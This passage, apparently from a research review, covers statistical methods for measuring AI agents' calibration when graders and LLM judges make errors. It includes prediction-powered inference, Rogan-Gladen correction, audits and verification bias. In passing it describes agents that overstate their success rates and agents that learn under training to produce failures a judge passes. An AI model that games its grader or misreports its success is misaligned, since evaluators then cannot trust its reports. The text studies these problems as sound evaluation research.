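- **Binning.** As with ordinary ECE, opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Narrower bins reduce this error.
- **Sampling.** Each bin holds a limited number of tasks, and dividing by J magnifies the chance variation in their grades. Narrower bins increase this error.
- **Error rates.** If the evaluator's estimate of s or t is off by 0.05, the ECE can be off by up to 0.05 / J. That is 0.07 for a grader with J = 0.7 and 0.25 for one with J = 0.2.

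Even with the best choice of bin width, halving the limit on binning and sampling error takes eight times as many tasks, because the limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks. The limit can't serve as a confidence interval because it depends on the true error rates, which the evaluator doesn't know.

The corrected ECE is still too high in small samples, because ECE sums absolute differences, so chance differences in each bin add up instead of cancelling out. If a perfectly calibrated agent attempts 100 tasks, with its claims spread evenly over ten bins, an evaluator who knew every true outcome would still find an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With grades from the s = 0.9, t = 0.8 grader, the noise-corrected ECE would average about 0.16, even if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly. In Hanada and Futami's simulation of a perfectly calibrated predictor, the corrected ECE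 still averaged between 0.013 and 0.020 with 8,000 examples and three annotators.

The corrected labels can also replace raw grades in recalibration. On the income data, Platt scaling to the annotators' raw labels had raised the true ECE from 0.066 to 0.123, but scaling to corrected labels lowered it to 0.024. Recalibrating with corrected labels improved on the original classifier in eleven of the twelve comparisons. In the exception, a one-parameter adjustment called temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.121. The correction also helped with the photographs of animals and vehicles, where real people had made the errors and nobody had verified that they were claim-independent.

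### Corrected Brier and log scores

The Brier score needs some care, because squaring the difference between Z and the corrected label gives the wrong answer. Since Y is always 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the score for one task can be rewritten so that Y appears only once:

(Z − Y)² = Z² + (1 − 2Z) × Y

Replacing Y with U in the right-hand side gives a score with the correct average. If an agent states a 0.9 chance of success, its true score is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. For the grader with s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the corrected score is −0.10 on a pass and 1.04 on a fail. True successes pass 90% of the time, so their corrected scores average 0.01, and true failures pass 20% of the time, so theirs average 0.81.

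This is an example of a surrogate scoring rule. Liu and Chen introduced these rules in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018) to reward honest forecasts when the scorer sees only a noisy version of the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is strictly proper when it is computed from true outcomes, but not when it is computed from uncorrected grades, because forecasters then do best by stating the chance of a passing grade instead of the chance of success. Liu and Chen's correction restores the incentive to be honest. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the same property from the evaluator's side: a forecaster's average surrogate score converges to the Brier score that the true outcomes would have given.

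The proof requires the judge's error rates to be known and the same for all tasks. If an agent's confident tone makes the judge more lenient, that assumption fails and the corrected score no longer rewards honesty.

The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is more sensitive to label errors. If an agent states 0.999 on a correct patch and the tests wrongly fail it, the penalty is 6.9 instead of 0.001. A few such errors can dominate the average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when labels contain random errors, stating the true probability no longer earns the best expected log score, and that clamping, which moves extreme forecasts to a fixed limit, reduces the damage. In its example, where calibrated forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 5% of labels are wrong, clamping at the best limits, 0.09 and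 0.91, improves the average score only from 0.550 to 0.545.

A pass has a corrected label above 1, so its corrected log score falls without limit as the stated probability approaches 1. The average over many tasks is still right, but a program that searches for the recalibration with the lowest average score can lower it artificially by pushing probabilities toward 0 or 1. Hanada and Futami therefore keep the recalibrated probabilities away from 0 and 1.

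### Why weak graders make the correction unstable

Every correction so far divides by J. If the pass rate is one percentage point too high by chance, the estimated success rate is off by 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by 5 points when J is 0.2. Errors in the estimates of s and t grow in the same way. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

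Here p is the pass rate on n graded tasks, and the evaluator has trusted labels for m₀ failures and m₁ successes. The three terms in the brackets represent uncertainty about the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, respectively. Grading more tasks reduces only the first term.

Because of the division, an estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. If a grader with t = 0.8 and s = 0.9 passes 17 of 100 tasks, the estimated success rate is −4%, because the grader would pass 20 on average even if the agent had failed them all. Chance can easily produce a result like that when the true rate is near zero. A value far outside the range, like the −38% above, is a sign that the error rates are wrong for those tasks. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which hides this sign unless the evaluator also reports the uncut estimate.

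Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the corrected estimate can have a larger typical error than the raw pass rate, a result known in epidemiology since 2003. For example, a judge with s = 0.65 and t = 0.6 passes 52.5% of the work of an agent that succeeds half the time, so the raw rate is off by 2.5 points. Correcting it with error rates from 100 random labels removes the bias but introduces a standard error of about 19 points.

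Some real judges are this weak. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade biology answers by Gemma 3, J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the grades may have been uninformative, in which case the formula divides by zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its interval alongside any corrected result. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction recovers nothing when a gate passes everything, as the one on the coffee-ordering agent did.

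### How many labels are enough?

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with 1,000 graded tasks and 200 labels. The intervals contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost always missed it, except when the true success rate was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1. The judge has s = 0.9 and t = 0.7 and passes 30% of a very large number of tasks. This case is unusually easy because the judge would also pass 30% if the agent never succeeded, so the estimate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge passes 50%, 200 labels split evenly between successes and failures give an interval about 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 takes nearly 900 labels.

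An even split is often wasteful. If the agent fails most tasks, uncertainty about specificity matters more than uncertainty about sensitivity, so the evaluator should label more failures. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues derive the best ratio:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − t) / (1 − s)]

For their example with a pass rate of 30%, the ratio is about four labelled failures for every labelled success. The evaluator doesn't know s and t in advance, so they suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures, estimating s and t from those, and then choosing how many more of each to label. This is easiest when the evaluator already has a collection of known good and bad work, because otherwise nobody knows whether a piece of work is a success until an expert has checked it.

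An evaluator who has the labels could ignore the grader and use the experts' verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is often less precise than using only those verdicts, even with an unlimited number of grades. When s and t are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the correction to be more precise, even in the most favourable case, an agent that succeeds half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The GPT-4o judge on WebArena, with s = 0.89 and t = 0.76, would not be.

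### Measuring the grader's average mistake

The alternative is to estimate the grader's average mistake directly. The true gap is the average of Z − Y. Adding and subtracting G splits it in two:

gap = average of (Z − G) over all tasks + average of (G − Y) over the labelled tasks

The corrected gap has two parts. The first is the measured gap, which the evaluator can compute without experts. The second is the rate of wrong passes minus the rate of wrong fails, estimated from the sample. This method is called prediction-powered inference because it uses cheap predictions of the truth, here the grades, to supplement a small sample of trusted labels.

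This equation holds even if the grader's errors are related to the agent's claims. If the grader wrongly passes the agent's most confident failures, those wrong passes appear in a random sample at the same rate as in the benchmark. The method requires only that the labelled tasks are a random sample of the same agent's tasks and that the experts label them correctly. For example, if the evaluator sends the experts only tasks that the grader marked as failed, the sample will contain wrong fails but no wrong passes, and the correction will move the gap in the wrong direction.

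Suppose an agent's average claim is 0.80 and the grader passes 70% of its work, so the measured gap is 0.10. Experts review 100 tasks chosen at random and pass 55 of them, while the grader passed 68. In this sample, the grader overstates the pass rate by 0.68 − 0.55 = 0.13, so the corrected gap is 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23.

The uncertainty in the average mistake depends on how many tasks the grader and the trusted labels disagree on, as well as on the totals of 68 and 55. Those totals could come from 13 wrong passes and no other errors, or from 27 wrong passes and 14 wrong fails. The average mistake is 0.13 in both cases, but the individual mistakes vary more in the second. With d disagreements among 100 tasks, the variance of the average mistake is (d/100 − 0.13²) / 100. With 25 disagreements, the standard error is 0.048 and the 95% margin is about 0.09.

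The table compares several estimates of the gap calculated from the same totals. It assumes the benchmark is so large that the 100 labels are the only important source of uncertainty.

| Grader's errors on the labelled tasks | J | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered | Experts' verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 wrong passes, 0 wrong fails | 0.71 | 0.22 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
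| 19 wrong passes, 6 wrong fails | 0.47 | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |
| 27 wrong passes, 14 wrong fails | 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.63 | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 0.25 ± 0.10 |

The measured gap of 0.10 lies outside the prediction-powered interval in every row, though only just in the last.

### Which estimator is more precise?

When the labels are a random sample of the same agent's tasks, we can write all four estimates in the same form:

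success rate = experts' pass rate + k × (grader's pass rate on all tasks − grader's pass rate on the labelled tasks)

In the example, the grader passed 70% of all tasks but only 68% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the sample contained a slightly higher share of failures than the full set. Each method adjusts for this by multiplying the two-point difference by k. Using the experts' verdicts alone sets k to 0, prediction-powered inference sets it to 1, and Rogan-Gladen sets it to 1/J. In the last row, 1/J is nearly 7, so Rogan-Gladen turns a chance difference of two points into an adjustment of almost 14 points.

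The tuned version chooses the k that gives the smallest variance. For pass-or-fail grades in a large benchmark, this k is PPV + NPV − 1, the same quantity that determined how far grader errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. It is close to 1 for a very good grader and close to 0 for a useless one, so the method gives more weight to more accurate grades. With tuning, 100 expert labels are as useful as about 235 expert labels alone in the first row, about 133 in the middle row and 102 in the last row.

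Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering holds generally. In large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and no standard estimator is more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. They also compared the methods by using Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. With trusted labels for 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for tuned prediction-powered inference, 0.35 to 0.44 for the ordinary version, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen.

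But 10% of those datasets is only 41 to 49 votes, and a simple random sample of that size gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The AI judges added nothing useful. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so theory predicts very little gain, and estimating the best k from so few labels adds some noise.

Other results are also mixed. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a judge with a bias of about 13 points. Prediction-powered methods removed the bias and produced intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone. Reaching the same precision with only expert labels would have taken roughly 40% to 55% more of them. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared AI judges with workers' ratings, judge-assisted estimates typically varied as much as those from human labels alone, and their intervals were wider for every number of labels tested. In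 the same study, a constant fitted to the labels estimated the overall acceptance rate about as accurately as the calibrated judge did, so a corrected average is no evidence that the grader can tell good work from bad.

When an AI judge gives scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, using those scores unadjusted can make estimates much less accurate than using the trusted labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated how often people preferred particular models, using 100 labels and an AI judge's raw scores. The average squared error was 0.495, compared with 0.0014 for the labels alone. Rescaling the scores to match the labels first brought the error 2.4% below that of the labels alone.

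One advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the labelled tasks don't have to be a random sample, or even have the same success rate as the benchmark, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An evaluator could therefore label one collection of work and reuse the grader's error rates for several agents. This is risky because Li shows that error rates measured on an older version of an agent can make a close comparison worse.

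### Labels for calibration as well as the average gap

Prediction-powered inference works for any measure that is an average over tasks. For the Brier score, the evaluator computes the average of (Z − G)² over all tasks and adds the average of (Z − Y)² − (Z − G)² over the labelled ones. As with the gap, this works even if the grader's errors depend on the claims.

The calibration curve needs many more labels, because the evaluator must estimate the grader's average mistake separately in each bin. With 100 labels spread over ten bins, each bin has only ten. If the grader and the experts disagree on a quarter of them, the margin of error for one bin is about 0.3, which is too wide to distinguish good calibration from severe overconfidence. Two or three wide bins are more realistic for a sample of this size.

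Rare claims need to be sampled deliberately, because a random sample includes few of them. In the 1,000-task example, the evaluator could draw 50 tasks at random from those the agent claimed and 50 from those it didn't, estimate the grader's error in each group, and weight the results by 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate of the overall gap stays unbiased, and the evaluator gets a much more precise estimate of the grader's error on the tasks where a claim-following judge does the most harm. The estimate of the overall gap becomes somewhat less precise, because fewer labels go to the group that contains most of the tasks.

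### Using bounds on the grader's errors

With few labels, the estimates of s and t can be implausible by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by restricting both rates to a range. Within these limits, they search for the combination of success rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed labels and grades most probable.

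The ranges come from the trusted labels. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, which contain the true rate with 75% probability if every value was equally plausible before the labels were seen. The intervals narrow as labels are added. Using these intervals reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered method and similar ones. A version that treats tasks separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

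Using a 75% interval introduces some bias, because the interval misses the true rate fairly often. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values instead causes a bias that no amount of data removes. When failures are rare, this bias comes mostly from a wrong value for sensitivity. Their theory doesn't cover the version they recommend, which uses the same labels to set the ranges and to fit the model, so the evidence for that version comes from experiments.

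An evaluator who doesn't trust any single value of s or t can report a range for the success rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows if we know only that the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b:

(pass rate + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ pass rate / a

The lower end applies if the grader passes every success and as many failures as b allows. The upper end applies if it passes no failures and fails as many successes as a allows. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the sensitivity is at least 0.85 and the specificity at least 0.5 for the agent with an average claim of 0.80 and a pass rate of 70%. The success rate is then between 40% and 82%, and the gap is between −0.02 and +0.40. These bounds hold however the grader's errors are related to the agent's claims, but here they are too wide to show whether the agent is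 overconfident.

### How wrong would the tests have to be?

Bounds are more useful when the measured gap is large. Kaddour and colleagues had no trusted labels for their patches, so we can't correct their results, but we can calculate how inaccurate the tests would have to be to overturn them. GPT-5.2-Codex stated an average confidence of 73%, but only 35% of its patches passed. For its true success rate to be 73%, the tests would have to fail about 52% of correct patches (a sensitivity of 0.48, as worked out earlier), even if every patch that passed was correct.

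The required share rises if the tests also pass bad patches:

| Assumed specificity of the tests | Correct patches the tests must fail for the gap to vanish | Correct patches the tests must fail to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.74 | 62% | 57% |

Chance in the choice of tasks could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The upper end of the margin of error for the pass rate is 44%. Even if the tests would pass that share of patches in a much larger sample, they would have to fail 40% of correct patches for the gap to disappear. If we take the 35% pass rate at face value and the tests pass at least 80% of correct patches, the true success rate is at most 44% and GPT's gap is at least 29 points.

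A small number of trusted labels could directly test whether the true gap is zero. If it were, 73 of the 100 patches would be correct. At most 35 of those passed, so at least 38 of the 65 failing patches, or 58%, would have to be correct. The looser tests that Aggarwal and Hu used passed a similar share of failed patches, 61%, but only on flagged tasks from a different benchmark. If the true gap were zero and experts reviewed 20 of GPT's failing patches, chosen at random, the chance that they would judge five or fewer correct would be below 1%.

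## Do a grader's error rates hold for another agent, and what if they do not?

Evaluators can reduce the number of expert labels they need by reusing a grader's measured error rates for other agents, but only if each new agent's successes and failures are, on average, as easy to grade as the ones the experts labelled. Clinicians learned long ago not to assume that a diagnostic test's error rates stay the same from one group of patients to another.

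### Error rates are averages over cases

*Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* argues that a test is fundamentally characterised by a threshold of detectability. The test finds people whose disease is above that threshold, for example because they carry enough bacteria, and misses the rest. Its sensitivity in a given group of patients is therefore the share who are above the threshold. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. In a hospital where 80% of patients with the disease have a severe case, its sensitivity is 84%. In a screening programme where 20% do, the same test has a sensitivity of 51%.

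Specificity varies too, because some people without the disease have other conditions that resemble it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this variation between groups the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

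Some agent runs are harder to grade than others. The AI judges in AgentRewardBench recognised most of the successes among short runs but fewer than half of those among the longest. If one agent solves tasks in a few steps and another takes fifty, the same judge will have different error rates for the two agents. This can happen even if the judge is not biased towards either agent and has no information about which one it is grading.

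### How reused error rates reverse a ranking

Ameur and colleagues worked out what happens when an evaluator corrects an agent's pass rate with error rates measured on other runs. Call the measured rates s₀ and t₀, and the judge's actual rates for this agent s* and t*. With plenty of data, the corrected success rate is off by:

bias = [θ × (s* − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t*)] / J₀

The first term covers the agent's successes, a share θ of its runs, and makes the estimate too low if the judge recognises fewer of them than the evaluator assumed. The second term covers the failures and makes the estimate too high if the judge catches fewer of them than assumed. Dividing by J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1 magnifies both errors when the judge is weak.

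A judge might be lenient on short runs (s = 0.9, t = 0.7) and harsh on long ones (s = 0.5, t = 0.9). An evaluator measures the judge's error rates on a labelled collection in which half of the successes and half of the failures are long, and gets s₀ = 0.7 and t₀ = 0.8. The evaluator then uses these rates for two agents that each claim an average success probability of 70%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
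|---|---|---|
| Share of long runs, among successes and failures alike | 80% | 20% |
| Judge's actual sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Judge's actual specificity | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 40% | 54% |
| Success rate corrected with the reused rates | 41% | 68% |
| True self-assessment gap | +10 points | +20 points |
| Gap after correction | +29 points | +2 points |

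For agent A, the formula gives [0.6 × (0.58 − 0.70) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.86)] / 0.5, or −19 points. For agent B it gives +18 points. As a result, A looks much worse than B although it is the better agent, and B looks almost perfectly calibrated although it is the more overconfident one. The raw pass rates already ranked the agents in the wrong order, and the correction widened the gap between them from 14 points to 27.

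The weaker of two agents ranks higher when the difference between their biases favours it and is larger than the true difference between them. Bias arises only if an agent's runs differ from the labelled ones in a way that affects the judge's accuracy, so a judge that is equally poor on every kind of run causes no such bias.

Ameur and colleagues point out that a majority vote over several verdicts from the judge can increase the bias as well as reduce it. In the example, three independent votes per run would give corrected success rates of 42% and 66%, which are still in the wrong order.

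### Evidence that reuse fails

Ameur and colleagues used 250 runs of a partly simulated benchmark with four agents to test whether a judge's average error rates can be reused for each agent. They measured those rates exactly, so any remaining error had to come from reusing them. The corrected success rates were off by 17 points on average, and the bias for the worst-affected agent was 24.5 points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly.

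When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs, the bias was below 0.3 points for every agent, and the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. The benchmark shows how badly reusing error rates can fail. It doesn't show how badly reuse usually fails, because the size of the failure depends on how strongly the simulated agents differed. Ameur and colleagues say that tests with real agents and live judges are still needed.

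Fiedler found a severe failure with real judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler measured their error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as an evaluator might when a new model challenges one that already has labels. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

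| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +5 | +5 |
| Raw pass rates | −13 (−17 to −8) | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33 (−49 to −19) | −22 (−34 to −12) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0 (−64 to +53) | −7 (−64 to +35) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +15 (+6 to +24) | +14 (+4 to +22) |

With the reused rates, both judges put Gemma far behind, and neither interval comes close to zero. Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The bias formula predicts that this would make Gemma's estimated accuracy about 46 points too low, and it was 52 points too low. Gemma 4 31B also recognised only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so bias against a rival family can't be the cause. Part of the difference may come from the task, since a judge can reasonably reject poor reasoning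 that happened to end in the right answer.

Measuring separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which also used labels from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and one of its two intervals missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's Youden index differs between the models. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but the lack of one doesn't make it safe to do so. On maths questions, the difference was not statistically significant for either judge, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet Mistral Large's corrected results put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval from 3 to 16.

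### Comparing agents' self-assessments

Any bias in the estimated success rate shifts the self-assessment gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. If an evaluator reuses a grader's error rates across agents, one agent may therefore appear more overconfident than another only because its work is harder to grade.

The same problem arises when developers compare an agent before and after training. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks, and training lowers its average claim from 80% to 70%. The true gap between its claims and its success rate falls from 30 points to 20. But training also makes the agent's failures more polished, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.8 to 0.7 but leaves its sensitivity at 0.9. If the developer keeps using the old error rates, the corrected success rate rises by 7 points and the gap appears to fall to 13. The gap would have appeared to shrink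 by 7 points even if the agent's claims had not changed.

Training an agent is most likely to change a judge's error rates when the judge's verdicts are part of the training signal, because the agent can then learn to produce the kinds of failure that the judge passes. Training could also make the agent's successes harder to recognise, which would make a real improvement in self-assessment look smaller than it was. To compare two versions of an agent, an evaluator needs trusted labels for outputs from both.

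### Why not measure error rates for each kind of run?

An evaluator could sort runs by traits such as length and type of task, and measure the judge's error rates within each group. In the example above, separate rates for short and long runs would give the right success rate for both agents. But the number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Ameur and colleagues simulated four lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use, which makes 48 groups. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labelled runs, the share was only 80%, and the estimated success rate was off by nearly 8 percentage points on average.

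For groups without enough labels, the safest option is to report a range. In one example, the judge's error rates were unknown for 20% of an agent's runs. Successes among the other runs made up 44.5% of all runs, so the overall success rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming the judge was as accurate on the unfamiliar runs as on the short runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

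### Auditing a random sample

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit of the agent's own runs when there is money for human labels. The evaluator gives every run a known chance of going to an expert and weights each result by one divided by that chance. A run with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times because it also represents nine similar runs that nobody checked.

Suppose a grader passes 700 of an agent's 1,000 runs. The evaluator suspects that the grader struggles with long runs, so experts check a larger share of those.

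| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of an audit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Runs audited | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong passes found | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong fails found | 2 | 34 |
| Net correction in the sample | −8 | +30 |
| Weight | 10 | 2 |
| Net correction for all runs | −80 | +60 |

The estimated number of successes is 700 − 80 + 60 = 680, a success rate of 68%. If the evaluator ignored the weights and treated the 180 audited runs as typical, the average correction would be +12 points, giving an estimate of 82%. The experts found most of the wrong fails because they checked so many long runs.

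Here the grade is the starting guess for each run, as in ordinary prediction-powered inference. Ameur and colleagues use a better guess, m, from a statistical model that predicts success from the grade and the features of the run. Each run then contributes:

m + (R / φ) × (Y − m)

R is 1 if an expert checked the run and 0 otherwise, φ is the chance of a check, and Y is the expert's verdict. The average over all runs is the estimated success rate, and the gap is the average claim minus this rate.

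This works even if the model is badly wrong. Suppose it gives a failed run a 90% chance of success, and the run has a 10% chance of being audited. If nobody audits the run, it contributes 0.9. If an expert audits it and finds the failure, it contributes 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. The average contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, the correct value for a failure. A poor model makes the contributions vary more, which widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate.

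The guarantee comes from selecting runs for expert review at random. The evaluator has to give every run a nonzero chance of selection, set those chances before seeing any expert verdicts, and draw the runs independently. The model's prediction for a run must not use that run's own label. If reviewers instead pick the runs that look interesting, the selection chances are unknown and the weights are meaningless. The method also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct.

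Experts should audit runs more often when their outcomes are harder to predict. For a fixed number of labels, the margin of error is smallest when the chance of an audit is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is now the true success rate among runs with the same grade and features. The square root is 0.5 when success is as likely as failure and about 0.1 when 99% of such runs succeed, so experts should check the first kind of run about five times as often as the second. Giving every run a minimum chance of an audit prevents extreme weights, such as a single surprising verdict counting 1,000 times because its run had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being audited.

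Evaluators don't know m in advance, so Ameur and colleagues suggest auditing a small random batch first and using it to set each remaining run's chance of being audited. In their simulations, this two-stage design was no more precise than giving every run the same chance when there were 20,000 runs, and it reduced the variance by only about 5% even with 500,000. Most agent benchmarks have far fewer runs, so equal chances are usually good enough for estimating the average gap.

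Evaluators should also decide before they start how many runs to audit. If they check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it looks decisive, they will often stop when it misses the true value. In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 runs each, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. Ameur and colleagues describe wider intervals designed for repeated checking, which did so in 99.5%.

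### Checking only what the grader flagged

If experts review only the work that the grader failed, their corrections can only raise the success rate and make the agent look less overconfident. Suppose the grader passes 700 of 1,000 tasks, and experts review all 300 fails and find that 60 were good work. Correcting only those 60 raises the success rate from 70% to 76%. But if a fifth of the 700 passes were bad, the true rate is 62%. If the agent's average claim is 80%, the gap between claim and success rate appears to be 4 points when it is really 18.

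Medical researchers call this verification bias. It is common in screening, where doctors mainly order a biopsy after an abnormal result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
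| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. The correction gives the last row of the table. It lowers the sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%, and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

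The correction is equivalent to weighting each checked patient by the inverse of their chance of being checked, so each checked normal scan counts ten times. It requires that doctors chose whom to check by the scan result alone. If they also considered symptoms, the checked patients with normal scans were probably sicker than the unchecked ones.

Large weights also let a few patients change the result substantially. If the biopsies had found one cancer instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. With none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which about 10% had a biopsy, mostly those with high test results. The true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell anywhere from 0.58 to 0.86. They calculate that a study of only 100 patients, all biopsied, would have been about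 as precise. An evaluator who mostly checks an agent's confident claims and then corrects its AUROC would face the same problem.

### Checking only where claim and grade disagree

Another shortcut is to send experts only the tasks on which the agent's claim and the grade conflict, and to assume that both are right when they agree. Medical laboratories have long evaluated new tests this way, using a method called discrepant analysis. They run a third test on the samples where the new test and the existing one disagree, then revise the results. Statisticians including Hadgu and Miller criticised this method in the 1990s.

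The claim-following judge from the earlier 1,000-task example shows what goes wrong. The agent claimed success on 900 tasks and truly succeeded on 600.

| Claim and grade | Tasks | True successes | Successes after experts check the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed, passed | 711 | 551 | 711 (unchecked) |
| Claimed, failed | 189 | 29 | 29 |
| Not claimed, passed | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Not claimed, failed | 81 | 1 | 0 (unchecked) |
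| All tasks | 1,000 | 600 | 759 |

The experts make no mistakes on the 208 tasks they review, but their corrections move both estimates further from the truth. The apparent gap shrinks from 17 points to 14, while the true gap is 30. The apparent false-claim rate falls from 21% to 18%, while the true rate is 36%. The experts correct 29 wrong fails but never see the 160 wrong passes, all of which are on tasks where the agent claimed success.

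The claim-blind judge also wrongly passes 160 tasks, but the agent did not claim 32 of them, so the experts catch those errors and miss the other 128. The apparent gap stays at about 17 points, and the false-claim rate still moves away from the true value, falling from 25% to 21%.

The revision can only raise the agreement between claims and grades, because a check can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), for companies submitting tests to the US regulator, notes that even a coin flip in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, coin flips would raise the agreement between claims and grades from 79% to about 90%. In the guidance's own example, a test that actually detects 44 of 51 cases appears to detect 45 of 46 after the revision.

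The practice is still in use. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay compared to BioFire Respiratory* (2026) used a third test only on the samples where two respiratory virus tests disagreed, then evaluated both tests against the majority result of the three.

Checking disagreements is still a good way to find broken tests, and it shows whether the agent or the grader is right more often when they conflict. Here the grader was right in 179 of the 208 disagreements. To estimate the gap, however, experts must also check some of the agreements. Discrepant analysis gives most tasks no chance of being selected, and weighting the results cannot correct for tasks that are never checked.

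*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to do this by sampling from all four combinations of results and weighting each sample by the size of its group. In its invented example with 3,000 specimens, 800 expert checks estimated sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens. For the agent above, experts could also check a random 100 of the 711 tasks that the agent claimed and the judge passed. They would find about 22 failures, each representing about seven tasks. This would bring the estimated gap close to its true value of 30 points, with a margin of error of about six points.

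## Can true calibration be recovered with no trusted labels at all?

Sometimes no expert can check any of an agent's work, and the evaluator has only the agent's claims and the verdicts of graders that all make mistakes. This is almost never enough to determine the agent's true calibration with a single grader, but it can be with two or more graders whose errors are unrelated to one another and to the agent's claims.

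### Why agreement is not accuracy

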